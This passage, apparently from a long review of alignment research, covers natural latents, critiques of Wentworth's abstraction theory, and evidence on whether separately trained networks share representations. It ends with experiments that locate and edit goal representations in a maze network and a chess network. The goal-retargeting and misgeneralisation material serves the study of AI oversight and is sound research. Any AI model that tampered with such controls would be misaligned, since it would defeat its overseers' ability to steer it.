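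The approximate version follows from splitting up Alice's uncertainty. For any variables,

$$H(R\mid M) = I(R;X_1\mid M) + H(R\mid M,X_1).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about $R$ that $X_1$ removes for someone who already knows $M$. The second is whatever uncertainty is left. Since extra knowledge can't increase uncertainty on average, the second term is at most $H(R\mid X_1)$. For the first term, $X_1$ reveals at least as much about $R$ and $X_2$ together as about $R$ alone, which gives

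$$I(R;X_1\mid M) \le I(X_1;X_2\mid M) + I(R;X_1\mid M,X_2).$$

The last term can't be larger than the uncertainty about $R$ that remains given $X_2$, which is $H(R\mid X_2)$. Putting the pieces together,

$$H(R\mid M) \le I(X_1;X_2\mid M) + H(R\mid X_1) + H(R\mid X_2).$$

If $M$ nearly mediates and $R$ is nearly redundant, all three terms on the right are small, so $M$ nearly determines $R$.

Alice can get a guarantee of this kind by checking only her own model. If her variable is a natural latent, any mediating variable Bob uses will determine it. For example, if Bob describes a gas with 10,000 numbers that account for everything its chunks share, some function of those numbers gives the temperature. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the two variables determine each other, so they contain the same information.

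Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that among variables that mediate, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. The guarantee then requires that Alice's variable can be worked out from $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so Alice's variable must be possible to work out from $X_2$ as well. Together, these two requirements are redundancy.

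They suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check whether a concept will survive into theories nobody has thought of yet, the way Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose concepts change. If "oak" was a natural latent over two parts of the world, and the AI's new model makes the same predictions about those parts and still explains how they are connected, then the new model also determines "oak". The reasoning doesn't apply to an 18th-century idea of the soul if later science makes different predictions about the things souls were supposed to explain.

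### A coin flipped in two batches

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. They flip the chosen coin five times, and then five more times. Alice's concept $R$ is which coin was picked, which is one bit of information.

Three heads in a batch of five make the 80% coin four times as likely as the other. Four heads make it 64 times as likely, and five heads 1,024 times. The 20% coin gets the same support from two, one or no heads. Weighting the uncertainty after each kind of batch by how often it happens gives

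$$H(R\mid X_1) = 0.256\times0.722 + 0.416\times0.115 + 0.328\times0.011 \approx 0.24 \text{ bits}.$$

The second batch leaves the same uncertainty. If Bob's variable mediates exactly, it therefore determines the coin to within about 0.47 bits out of 1. Longer batches make the guarantee much stronger:

| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the coin after one batch (bits) | Most that can remain given any exact mediator (bits) |
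|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44, which guarantees nothing |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.0056 | 0.011 |

Bob may do better than the bound. If he remembers the first batch of five, his uncertainty about the coin is 0.24 bits rather than 0.47.

The bound also applies when Bob lacks the concept. If his variable tells him nothing about which coin it is, then $H(R\mid M)$ is a full bit. With batches of five, the mediation error $I(X_1;X_2\mid M)$ must then be at least $1-0.47=0.53$ bits. This is information shared by the two batches that Bob's variable doesn't account for, and after seeing the first batch he will predict the second worse than he could have.

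Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability and each batch has 1,000 flips. Their concept is the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether most of its flips were heads. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, so the bound guarantees that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits. This is worse than the result for 20 flips above, despite the much longer batches, because most of the uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, for which the majority could easily be heads or tails. The two coins in the first example have biases that are far apart.

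A more precise concept would be less redundant. With a nearly fair coin, 1,000 flips give the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points, so neither batch is enough to reliably determine it to the nearest point. The mathematics could therefore guarantee that two minds share the concept "mostly heads" without guaranteeing that they share "51% heads".

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, although they can disagree about everything else. It allows for errors in mediation and redundancy but not in this agreement. The assumption of exact agreement may be close enough to the truth for a gas or a coin. But a concept of values would have to explain human behaviour, and an AI that predicts it better than people can doesn't share their predictions.

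They also have to agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. The choice of division affects the result even in simple cases. Dividing a thousand rolls of a die into single rolls gives a very poor bound, while dividing them into two batches of 500 gives a much better one.

Bob's variable has to mediate too, and the proof doesn't show that a trained network will contain any mediating variable other than a copy of its input. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect networks to form natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel will tend to send that variable. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track it. Both reasons are plausible, but they concern what a well-designed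 system would do, and training may produce something else.

The theorem also takes Alice's concept as given. Nobody has shown that human values are a natural latent over anything, and it isn't obvious what the parts would be. One candidate is a person's behaviour in two different years. Redundancy would require either year alone to reveal what the person values, which is perhaps roughly true. Mediation looks much harder, because the two years also share the person's habits, vocabulary and mistakes, and a variable that made the years independent would have to include all of these. It would be closer to a complete personality than to a set of values, and it would contain the systematic errors that make human ratings a bad target.

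### The 2023 critiques and what later work answered

In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner published a detailed critique of Wentworth's mathematics, and Nate Soares published another. All four writers were sympathetic to Wentworth's aim. Soares had worked towards something similar at MIRI, and he questioned Wentworth about the proofs during a journey that took about 36 hours. He came away thinking that Wentworth had good intuitions but oversold his technical results.

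His main example was a theorem about resampling a large set of variables, each describing one window. The procedure repeatedly picks a window, discards its description, and samples a new one based on all the others. After many rounds, only features that the windows have in common, such as their typical width or tint, survive. Wentworth proposed that these features make up the abstraction "window". Soares found that the theorem worked only for an infinite number of variables. He also constructed a case in which the infinite result wasn't the limit of the finite ones, so it wouldn't be even approximately right for a large finite number. Since there are only finitely many windows, he considered the flaw fatal.

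Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a related objection, that a theory about infinite distance may miss most of the concepts people use, because those concepts are useful only at limited distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear is useful to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has wiped it out for an observer in another galaxy.

Natural latents largely resolved the objection about infinity. The bound in the coin example needs only two batches and gives the error in bits. Wentworth later called poor handling of approximation the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics. A researcher can also choose two parts of the gear that are close together, but that choice sets the scale, and the theorem doesn't determine which scales a mind will care about.

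**How the information is stored.** The results so far measure only how much information one variable contains about another. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that this information might be impossible to use. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a network stored "oak" scrambled by such a function, $H(R\mid M)$ would be zero, but nobody could recover "oak" from it. This is the most serious gap for both alignment strategies, because they need a simple embedding and the theorem guarantees only that some function exists, however complicated. Wentworth agreed with the criticism in 2023 and said the problem had become his main project. The December 2025 update still lists the representation of natural latents as an open problem.

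**The choice of variables.** Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a room, either both near the left wall or both near the right. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. Physicists describe such systems either by the two positions or by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them. In the second description, only the midpoint reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

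Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts. An agent's senses, for example, don't mix together five widely separated patches of space by default. Jenner wasn't convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass also mixes distant places and seems reasonable. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle this dispute, since it assumes that the agents agree on the parts. That assumption may be fair for a person and an AI that both see through eyes or cameras, but it is less clear what the parts are for a model that learns from text.

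**Whether there are separate concepts.** A mind could track a gear's rotational speed $\omega$ and its temperature $T$, or some mixture $a\omega+bT$, with each choice of $a$ and $b$ giving a slightly different concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires $\omega$ and $T$ to stand out from the mixtures, but the mathematics that Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed defined only the redundant information as a whole. Wentworth and Lorell have since made some progress by looking for pieces of a summary that are natural over different parts of a system, which can separate the wires and transistors of a circuit, for example. They say this works only to some extent.

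**Size of the summary.** The theorems do not address whether the summary is low-dimensional. Wentworth had written that it was now basically proven that low-dimensional summaries capture what matters far away. When Chan, Lang and Jenner objected, he conceded that he had been overexcited. For example, the natural latent over two identical copies of an encyclopedia is the entire text, because each copy completely determines the other.

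Wentworth had hoped to get compact summaries from a generalized version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem in statistics. Roughly, if a short summary of the data contains everything relevant to some unknown quantity, then most of the data must follow distributions from the exponential family, a class that includes the bell curve. Soares objected that the theorem assumes a short summary exists, which is what needs explaining. There may be no short summary even when the unknown quantity is simple. For coin flips, the number of heads contains all the evidence about the coin's bias. But for a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails, no summary shorter than the full set of measurements keeps all the evidence about the location of the centre, even if that is the only unknown.

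Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap and that he had kept confusing the two quantities. He also told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof connecting the theorem to redundant information was wrong, and that he was 80% sure the claim itself was false.

Soares expected a further problem even if someone repaired the mathematics. He thought that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include an enormous number of other natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it uses. The translation theorem doesn't contradict this, because it covers a mind that models how two particular parts of the world are connected. A mind with no reason to model that connection may never form the concept.

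Natural latents also omit the laws that relate concepts to one another. The conditions might pick out the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but they don't give the equation that connects them. A planner needs such laws because it has to predict how changing one variable will affect the others. Wentworth and Lorell would also like to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules from a summary, but they don't know how to do this efficiently.

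### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* offers an alternative to natural latents. Shallow Review lists it alongside them, together with an explanation by Abram Demski. Roughly, Eisenstat asks how to organize information so that someone can answer any particular question by looking up as little as possible. The separate entries in a well-organized store serve as concepts. Dividing knowledge into separate concepts is therefore central from the start, whereas Wentworth and Lorell first define everything that two parts share and then try to break it up.

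### The theorem Wentworth hopes for

Wentworth hoped to supply the missing connection to real networks with what he calls a "grand theorem". *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes the goal as showing that when training or evolution shapes a system, certain structures inside it tend to match natural abstractions in its environment. The theorem would apply to both brains and neural networks, so it would link a structure in a network to a human concept when both represent the same thing in the world.

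Such a theorem would tell researchers which parts of a network to read and what those parts stand for. Wentworth thought this would remove the main obstacle to retargeting, provided that networks contain a general-purpose search. The theorem could also lead to an instrument he calls a pragmascope, which would list the natural abstractions in an environment. Researchers would train a network on the environment, find the structures that the theorem picks out and translate them into a form people can read.

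Until then, researchers have to guess which parts of a network to treat as units, and Wentworth warns that they can mistake the result of a bad guess for a discovery about the network. For example, someone might try to describe a neural network as a decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, find that the tree is gigantic, and conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated. But the tree's size may only show that decision trees are a bad way to describe the network.

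The warning also applies to mathematicians. Wentworth thinks that inexperienced theorists most often go wrong by adopting a convenient definition too early. He once tried a simple definition by looking for a small probabilistic model inside equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria respond to chemicals around them. The results were extremely unstable, because the definition left too many ways to match the model to the equations. Mediation and redundancy are better justified, since the translation theorem shows what they guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that networks are built out of variables that satisfy them.

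As of the December 2025 update, the grand theorem was still only a hope. The update suggests that the half about networks will probably rest on singular learning theory, which describes mathematically how the set of weights that fit the data well affects what a network learns. The reader who estimated how long gradual training takes to find complex solutions objected that the basic theory ignores gradual training and describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the weights. Wentworth and Lorell also describe a more empirical approach, in which researchers train networks of several designs on images or video of physical systems and look for what the networks represent in common.

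## Comparisons of what separately trained networks learn

Researchers have compared many separately trained networks, even without a theorem about which parts to read. They give two networks the same inputs, such as a thousand photographs, and check whether the two sets of activations are organized alike. Most methods compare relationships between inputs, such as whether both networks represent an oak as more like an elm than like a bus. Comparing the activations number by number wouldn't work, because the networks may have different numbers of dimensions and use them in any order.

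### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and large enough networks are supposed to recover the reality that produced them.

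They measured agreement by nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input $i$, this method lists the $k$ other inputs that network A represents as most similar to it, $N_A(i)$, makes the same list for network B, and computes the fraction that the lists share:

$$s_i=\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If four of an oak's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the oak scores 0.4. The overall score is the average over all inputs.

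Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did better on a range of visual tasks also represented images more similarly. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how much the two kinds of model overlapped in which items they represented as close to each other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it overlapped with the vision models, even though it had learned only from text. But the overlap score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

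They expect convergence partly because few representations work well for many tasks at once. They also gave a mathematical argument about networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. In an ideal case, the similarity between a network's representations of $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than chance would predict. For example, suppose cows appear in 10% of scenes, grass in 10%, and both in 4%. They occur together four times as often as chance, which gives $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If photographs and sentences both record every scene completely, networks trained on either will learn the same figure. But writers often leave out what readers already expect. If sentences mention each just as often but mention them together only 1.5% of the time, the figure for text is about 0.6 bits.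 Huh and colleagues acknowledged that their proof strictly holds only when both kinds of data contain the same information.

### Scores that rise with a network's size

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. A score of 1 means that the patterns match perfectly. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide networks can score highly on CKA even if they have nothing in common. Suppose two networks produce pure random noise in $d$ dimensions, and researchers compare them on $n$ inputs. The expected score is roughly

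$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for networks with 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 for networks with 4,096. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions. Nearest-neighbour overlap mostly avoids this problem because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the networks' width, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

Deep networks have another advantage because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 40-layer one gives 960 pairs of layers, so some may match well by luck.

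Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeating the whole analysis many times with the captions randomly shuffled among the images. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. If that threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes $(0.6-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.2$.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the two models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on these neighbour relations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation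 Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

### What happens with more pictures

Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly crude. If a collection of 1,024 pictures contains only two cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in both networks. With millions of pictures, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision model may be another car photographed from the same angle, while its nearest neighbour in a language model may be a caption about the same make of car.

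In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this with up to 15 million images and captions. The overlap between a vision model's and a language model's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but the two lists of neighbours had almost nothing in common. Overlap stayed much higher for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, at between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

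The overlap between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew when the neighbourhood was always the closest 1% of items. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, enough to cover a category as broad as wheeled vehicles. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that remained after the correction by Gröger and colleagues may be about broad categories.

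Koepke and colleagues next tested whether short captions were the cause. They used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then compared how different networks ranked the distances between all the pictures, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models, but the gains stopped at 100–250 words, with agreement at only 51–58% of the level that vision models reached with one another. Language models from different families agreed almost perfectly about which captions within a category were most alike, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. So the finer structure isn't noise, but networks trained on text organize it differently from networks trained on images.

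The trend with capability was also weaker than it had looked. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those with higher scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer agreed more with vision models. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction and common sense. They compared each language model with a fixed set of vision models, so perhaps agreement would rise further if the vision models improved too.

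Researchers still disagree about how to summarize this evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the case for convergence "already overwhelming", though it notes that different measures give inconsistent results. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes ranking the criteria for agreement from strongest to weakest and describing what two networks share in terms of the criteria they meet. That seems more useful than asking whether networks converge, since a network could easily share the concept "tree" with people but group trees differently.

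### Translating one network's representations into another's

If two networks organize the same material in nearly the same way, someone should be able to match their representations without knowing which ones belong together. An astronomer could line up two unlabelled star charts in the same way, by the shapes of the constellations. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with text embeddings in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding is the single vector that a model produces for a whole passage, and similar passages get nearby vectors.

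"Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" describes vec2vec, a translator that converts each of two models' embeddings into the other's. It was trained on one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other's embeddings of a million different passages, all from a dataset of search questions and answers from Wikipedia. During training, another network learned to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learned to fool it. The training also required that embeddings stay nearly unchanged when translated to the other model's space and back, and that translation preserve the similarities between passages.

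The researchers tested the translator by translating embeddings and finding the closest match to each among 8,192 real embeddings from the target model. On new passages from the same dataset, the closest match was the right one 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

Some of these successes probably reflect a shared starting point. Three of the models (GTE, E5 and Stella) build on the same earlier network, BERT, and their embeddings matched correctly 99–100% of the time without translation. The pairs built on different networks are better evidence. Almost none of their embeddings matched correctly without translation, but with vec2vec, 82–100% did.

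The same translators did much worse on medical records, which they had not seen in training:

| Translation | Underlying networks | Right match, familiar text | Right match, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | BERT to BERT | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | RoBERTa to T5 | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | T5 to BERT | 84% | 1% |

In the GTR-to-E5 case, the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and its target fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.) But the right record ranked about 1,400th on average among the 8,192 candidates. Medical records resemble one another, so translations can have a high average similarity to their targets without distinguishing the right record from similar ones. Jha and colleagues also kept the best of several training runs, because this kind of training is unstable.

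### Matching features and swapping activations

The methods so far compare whole representations, but engineers who want to use one concept need to know whether that concept matches across networks. Dravid and colleagues found neurons that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of separately trained vision models, and called them Rosetta neurons (as described by Huh and colleagues).

For language models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. They can run two models on the same text and match features that become active in the same places. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, a commenter on *Alignment By Default*, cited *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* as an example. These matches can be misleading. The list of features depends on the autoencoder's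 settings, so "tree" may be one feature in one model and separate features for oaks and pines in another. Every feature has some best match, so researchers need to check how good the matches would be by chance. Matched features may still have different effects on what their networks do.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's intermediate outputs. To do this, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still performed well, particularly when they joined the two at early layers. Merullo and colleagues later found that a single linear layer was enough to connect a vision model to a language model for captioning images. But Koepke and colleagues cite evidence that networks can be stitched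 together successfully even when their internal representations differ.

A more specific test is to copy the value of one variable from one network into another. Suppose one network has counted five objects and another has counted three. If researchers copy the part of the first network's activations that represents the count into the second network, the second should behave as if it had counted five. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) did this for variables such as the number of items in a counting task. The method learns an invertible linear transformation of each network's activations that aligns the parts that represent the variable. The transfer worked between networks with different random starting weights and between different architectures.

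Copying a value from one network to another gives better evidence of a shared concept than a correlation does, because the copied value has to have the right effect. But researchers need to know in advance what that effect should be, and nobody can specify the effect of a slightly different value for "fairness" as precisely as the effect of replacing three with five.

### Comparisons with people

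Both alignment strategies also need networks' concepts to match people's. Some of the clearest evidence that they do comes from colour. Abdou and colleagues found that language models trained only on text represent colours in an arrangement close to the one people perceive. Huh and colleagues reproduced this and got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in images. They also cite studies in which networks match human judgements of visual similarity, or patterns of activity in the brain, without being trained to do either.

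*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives predictions about brains from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains and networks approach the same representation, language models should match brain data better when they are larger, train on a wider range of tasks or learn from more than one kind of data. Tests of these predictions have the same measurement problems as comparisons between networks. Gröger and colleagues point to earlier work in which the choice of measure changed which models looked most like the brain.

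*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether the differences between networks and brains are all noise. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular organism perceives it, such as the world a bat perceives through echoes. On this view, some representations may suit only some systems, so two good systems could differ without either being wrong.

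### Why networks agree

Wentworth attributes the agreement between networks to structure in the world, but networks might also agree because they have similar training data or similar designs.

Comparing untrained networks is one way to check how much similarity comes from design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. The paper concludes that much of the agreement comes from shared architecture and that learning makes the models less alike. The comparison does show that a high score needn't reflect anything learned. However, an untrained network probably preserves many of the similarities already present in its input, so two such networks can agree without having any concepts. Training could lower the overall score while also giving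 both networks a concept of trees.

The other comparisons each remove some common causes of agreement but leave others in place:

| Comparison | What differs | What the systems still share |
|---|---|---|
| Vision models trained on different photographs | The images | Often the type of network, and people's choices about what to photograph |
| Embedding models built on T5, BERT and RoBERTa | The underlying network and much of its training | The transformer design and human-written text |
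| Vision models and language models | The kind of data and the training task | A world that people photographed and described |
| Networks and brains | The physical system and how it learns | Human-scale experience, and for language models, text produced by brains |

None of these comparisons can separate structure in the world from the way people record it. Cameras detect roughly the light that human eyes detect, and people point them at things they find interesting. Even a vision model and a language model that share no training examples have both learned from data that people chose to record.

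A better design would vary each cause separately. Researchers could build simulated worlds with different underlying structure, record each through several kinds of sensor, and train networks of several designs on the recordings. If networks agreed whenever they were trained on the same world, and disagreed when only their sensors or designs matched, structure in the world would be the best explanation. Researchers could also use simulated worlds to test networks that predict the effects of actions, which is the kind of network a planner needs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such networks as "largely unexplored".

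Why language models have human-like concepts matters less at first for the two alignment strategies than for Wentworth's theory. Even if the models have these concepts only because they learn from human writing, both strategies can still use them. The danger comes when developers change the training. An AI that learns mostly from simulations or from other AIs might then lose the human concepts, whereas it could still learn them if they came from structure in the world. Even a small change can have some effect. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, agreed less with language models after fine-tuning on an image-labelling task.

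### Whether value concepts match as well as object concepts

The evidence so far is mostly about objects and general text. Huh et al., Gröger et al. and Koepke et al. used photographs, captions, video and audio, while Jha et al. used search questions, tweets, emails and medical records. None of them measured agreement on moral concepts separately, so their results don't show whether "fairness" matches across networks as closely as "tree" does, or whether it matches across cultures.

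Separately trained networks may match less well on human values. Wentworth himself said that values vary between cultures much more than the category "tree" does. Huh and colleagues gave the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of something images can't express. If images contain little information about such concepts, agreement between vision and language models is poor evidence that models learn them in similar ways. Agreement between models trained on different languages would be more relevant. Huh and colleagues describe work by Moschella and colleagues, who got a text encoder trained on English to work with a decoder trained on French. This suggests that the two models organized text in similar ways, but it doesn't show that their moral concepts matched.

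Cirstea suggested looking for shared values directly. Researchers could show the same material to several people and AIs that they have good reason to think hold the relevant values, and look for representations that all of them share. A representation found in only one could be a quirk of that person or AI.

A good test of value concepts would also include object concepts that occur about as often in the training text, so that a low score for values couldn't be explained by less data. It would need models trained separately on different languages, because a single multilingual model might apply one culture's concept to all of them. It would also need judgements from people in each culture, because two models might represent "fair" in the same way even though a Japanese reader and a Brazilian reader would apply the word to different cases.

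Even a perfect match between models wouldn't answer Leong's objection about concepts of what people *say* they value, because these concepts could match across models just as well. Researchers would need to find cases where what people say they value differs from what they do value, and check which of the two the matching representation corresponds to.

### Borderline trees

Hobson predicted in 2020 that separately trained networks would often disagree about borderline trees. He thought that whether a network counted a sparkly plastic Christmas tree as a tree, for example, would depend on its training data and architecture, and perhaps even on its random starting weights.

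Wentworth expected much more agreement. When another commenter on *Alignment By Default* suggested that an AI might think of trees as green masses, Wentworth replied that such an AI would need a separate model for trees in autumn and winter, or else predict them badly. He added that it wouldn't know whether something it learned about green trees applied to bare ones. This is a good reason to expect networks to agree that a bare oak is a tree. It gives little reason to expect agreement about the plastic Christmas tree, because a network can predict forests equally well whether or not it counts a plastic tree as a tree.

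Overall similarity scores are a poor test of this disagreement. Suppose 45% of the test images are clear trees, which two networks both score 1, and 45% are clearly something else, which both score 0. The other 10% are borderline, and on these each network gives a random score between 0 and 1, independently of the other. The correlation between the networks is then

$$\frac{0.9\times\frac14}{0.9\times\frac14+0.1\times\frac1{12}}\approx 0.96,$$

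even though they don't agree at all on the borderline cases.

Koepke and colleagues' results are more relevant to the question. Networks trained on the same kind of data had an overlap of 0.35–0.62, so roughly four to six of every ten nearest neighbours differ. Between vision and language models, almost all differ. This fits Hobson's expectation that agreement gets worse for finer distinctions. But the results don't confirm his prediction, because two networks can differ in which trees they represent as most alike and still classify the same things as trees.

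It can also be unclear what a matching "tree" feature represents. If something in a mind responds to trees and sometimes to tall bushes, it might represent trees and make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "tree or tall bush". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a way to settle such questions, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation. It suggests looking at how systems use their representations in tasks.

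A fairly simple direct test of Hobson's prediction would be to find the direction in each network that best separates clear trees from everything else, then compare the networks' scores on borderline images alone. Researchers would also need to compare networks that differ only in their starting weights, to see how much disagreement comes from chance. They would need to ask people about the same images too, since people also disagree about borderline trees. The concept is less suitable as a goal if networks disagree with people much more than people disagree with one another.

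## Experiments that look for internal search and redirect it

Retargeting requires a network to have a search that engineers can point at its concept of human values, however closely that concept matches people's own. In 2022, the arguments about whether trained networks contain such a search were mostly theoretical. Researchers have since looked inside networks that solve mazes, play chess and push boxes around a puzzle board, and tried changing what they found. Games suit this work because people already know what a good plan looks like, and because parts of these networks correspond to squares on the board.

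### Four different findings

An experiment of this kind might find any of four things. On the small grid with a wall and a gap, they would be:

1. Look-ahead: the network represents squares it will reach later, and this affects its next move. It goes up from S because it will need to be at the gap.
2. Search: the network produces several routes or pieces of routes, works out where they lead and picks between them.
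3. A separable goal: the network keeps its destination, A, somewhere that its planning process reads, so engineers can overwrite it with B.
4. Competence under a new goal: after the edit, the network reaches B about as reliably as it used to reach A.

Retargeting requires that the network have a separable goal, that it remain competent when given a new one, and that it do enough planning for the edit to matter. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. A network could compare thousands of routes to one destination and have no way to switch to a different one. A network could also move towards any coordinate that engineers write into it without planning anything.

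### A maze network that partly follows an edited goal

The first experiments, reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes still heads for the top right, which is the same problem as with the delivery robot that learned to go to lifts.

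In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict its choice 82% of the time from three distances. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps to it. This would be odd for a planner, because cheese on the other side of a wall can be close in a straight line but many steps away. It seems more likely that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the behaviour.

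The network processes its picture of the maze as a stack of channels, each of which is a small map. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, and 11 of them light up where the cheese is. To test whether the network uses these 11, the researchers replaced their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. (Even a perfect edit wouldn't score 100%, since moving the cheese often leaves the best next move the same.)

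They then wrote a destination in by hand. Setting just one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they took the probability $p_i$ that the network gave to the right move at each step of the direct route, and calculated the geometric mean

$$\bar p = (p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

On 13×13 mazes, this per-step probability averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. If the probability is 0.695 at every step, the chance of making no wrong move on a ten-step route is $0.695^{10}$, or about 2.6%. The agent can recover from a wrong move, so it would arrive more often than that.

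Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. The edits were less effective for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. So the edits influenced where the agent went but didn't fully replace its old tendencies.

Another set of edits makes it doubtful that the network has a simple setting for how much it pursues cheese. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner strengthened the agent's tendency to go there, but subtracting it had no effect.

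Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so any edit of this kind may change where the network represents the cheese as being without changing what it pursues. Suppose engineers want the delivery robot to go to the mail room. They could make "mail room" its goal, or make it perceive a lift where the mail room is. Either edit might get the robot to the right door. But retargeting requires changing the goal, because a robot that still pursues lifts might wait for the door to open, or correct its mistake and leave.

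The experiment provides little evidence about search. Mini and colleagues didn't work out how the network uses the cheese's position to choose a move, and their mazes had no loops, so there was only one direct route to any square. Later researchers chose tasks that required more planning and tried to find out how the planning worked.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers, but is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer that treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a word, so researchers can examine the activations for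 one square at a time.

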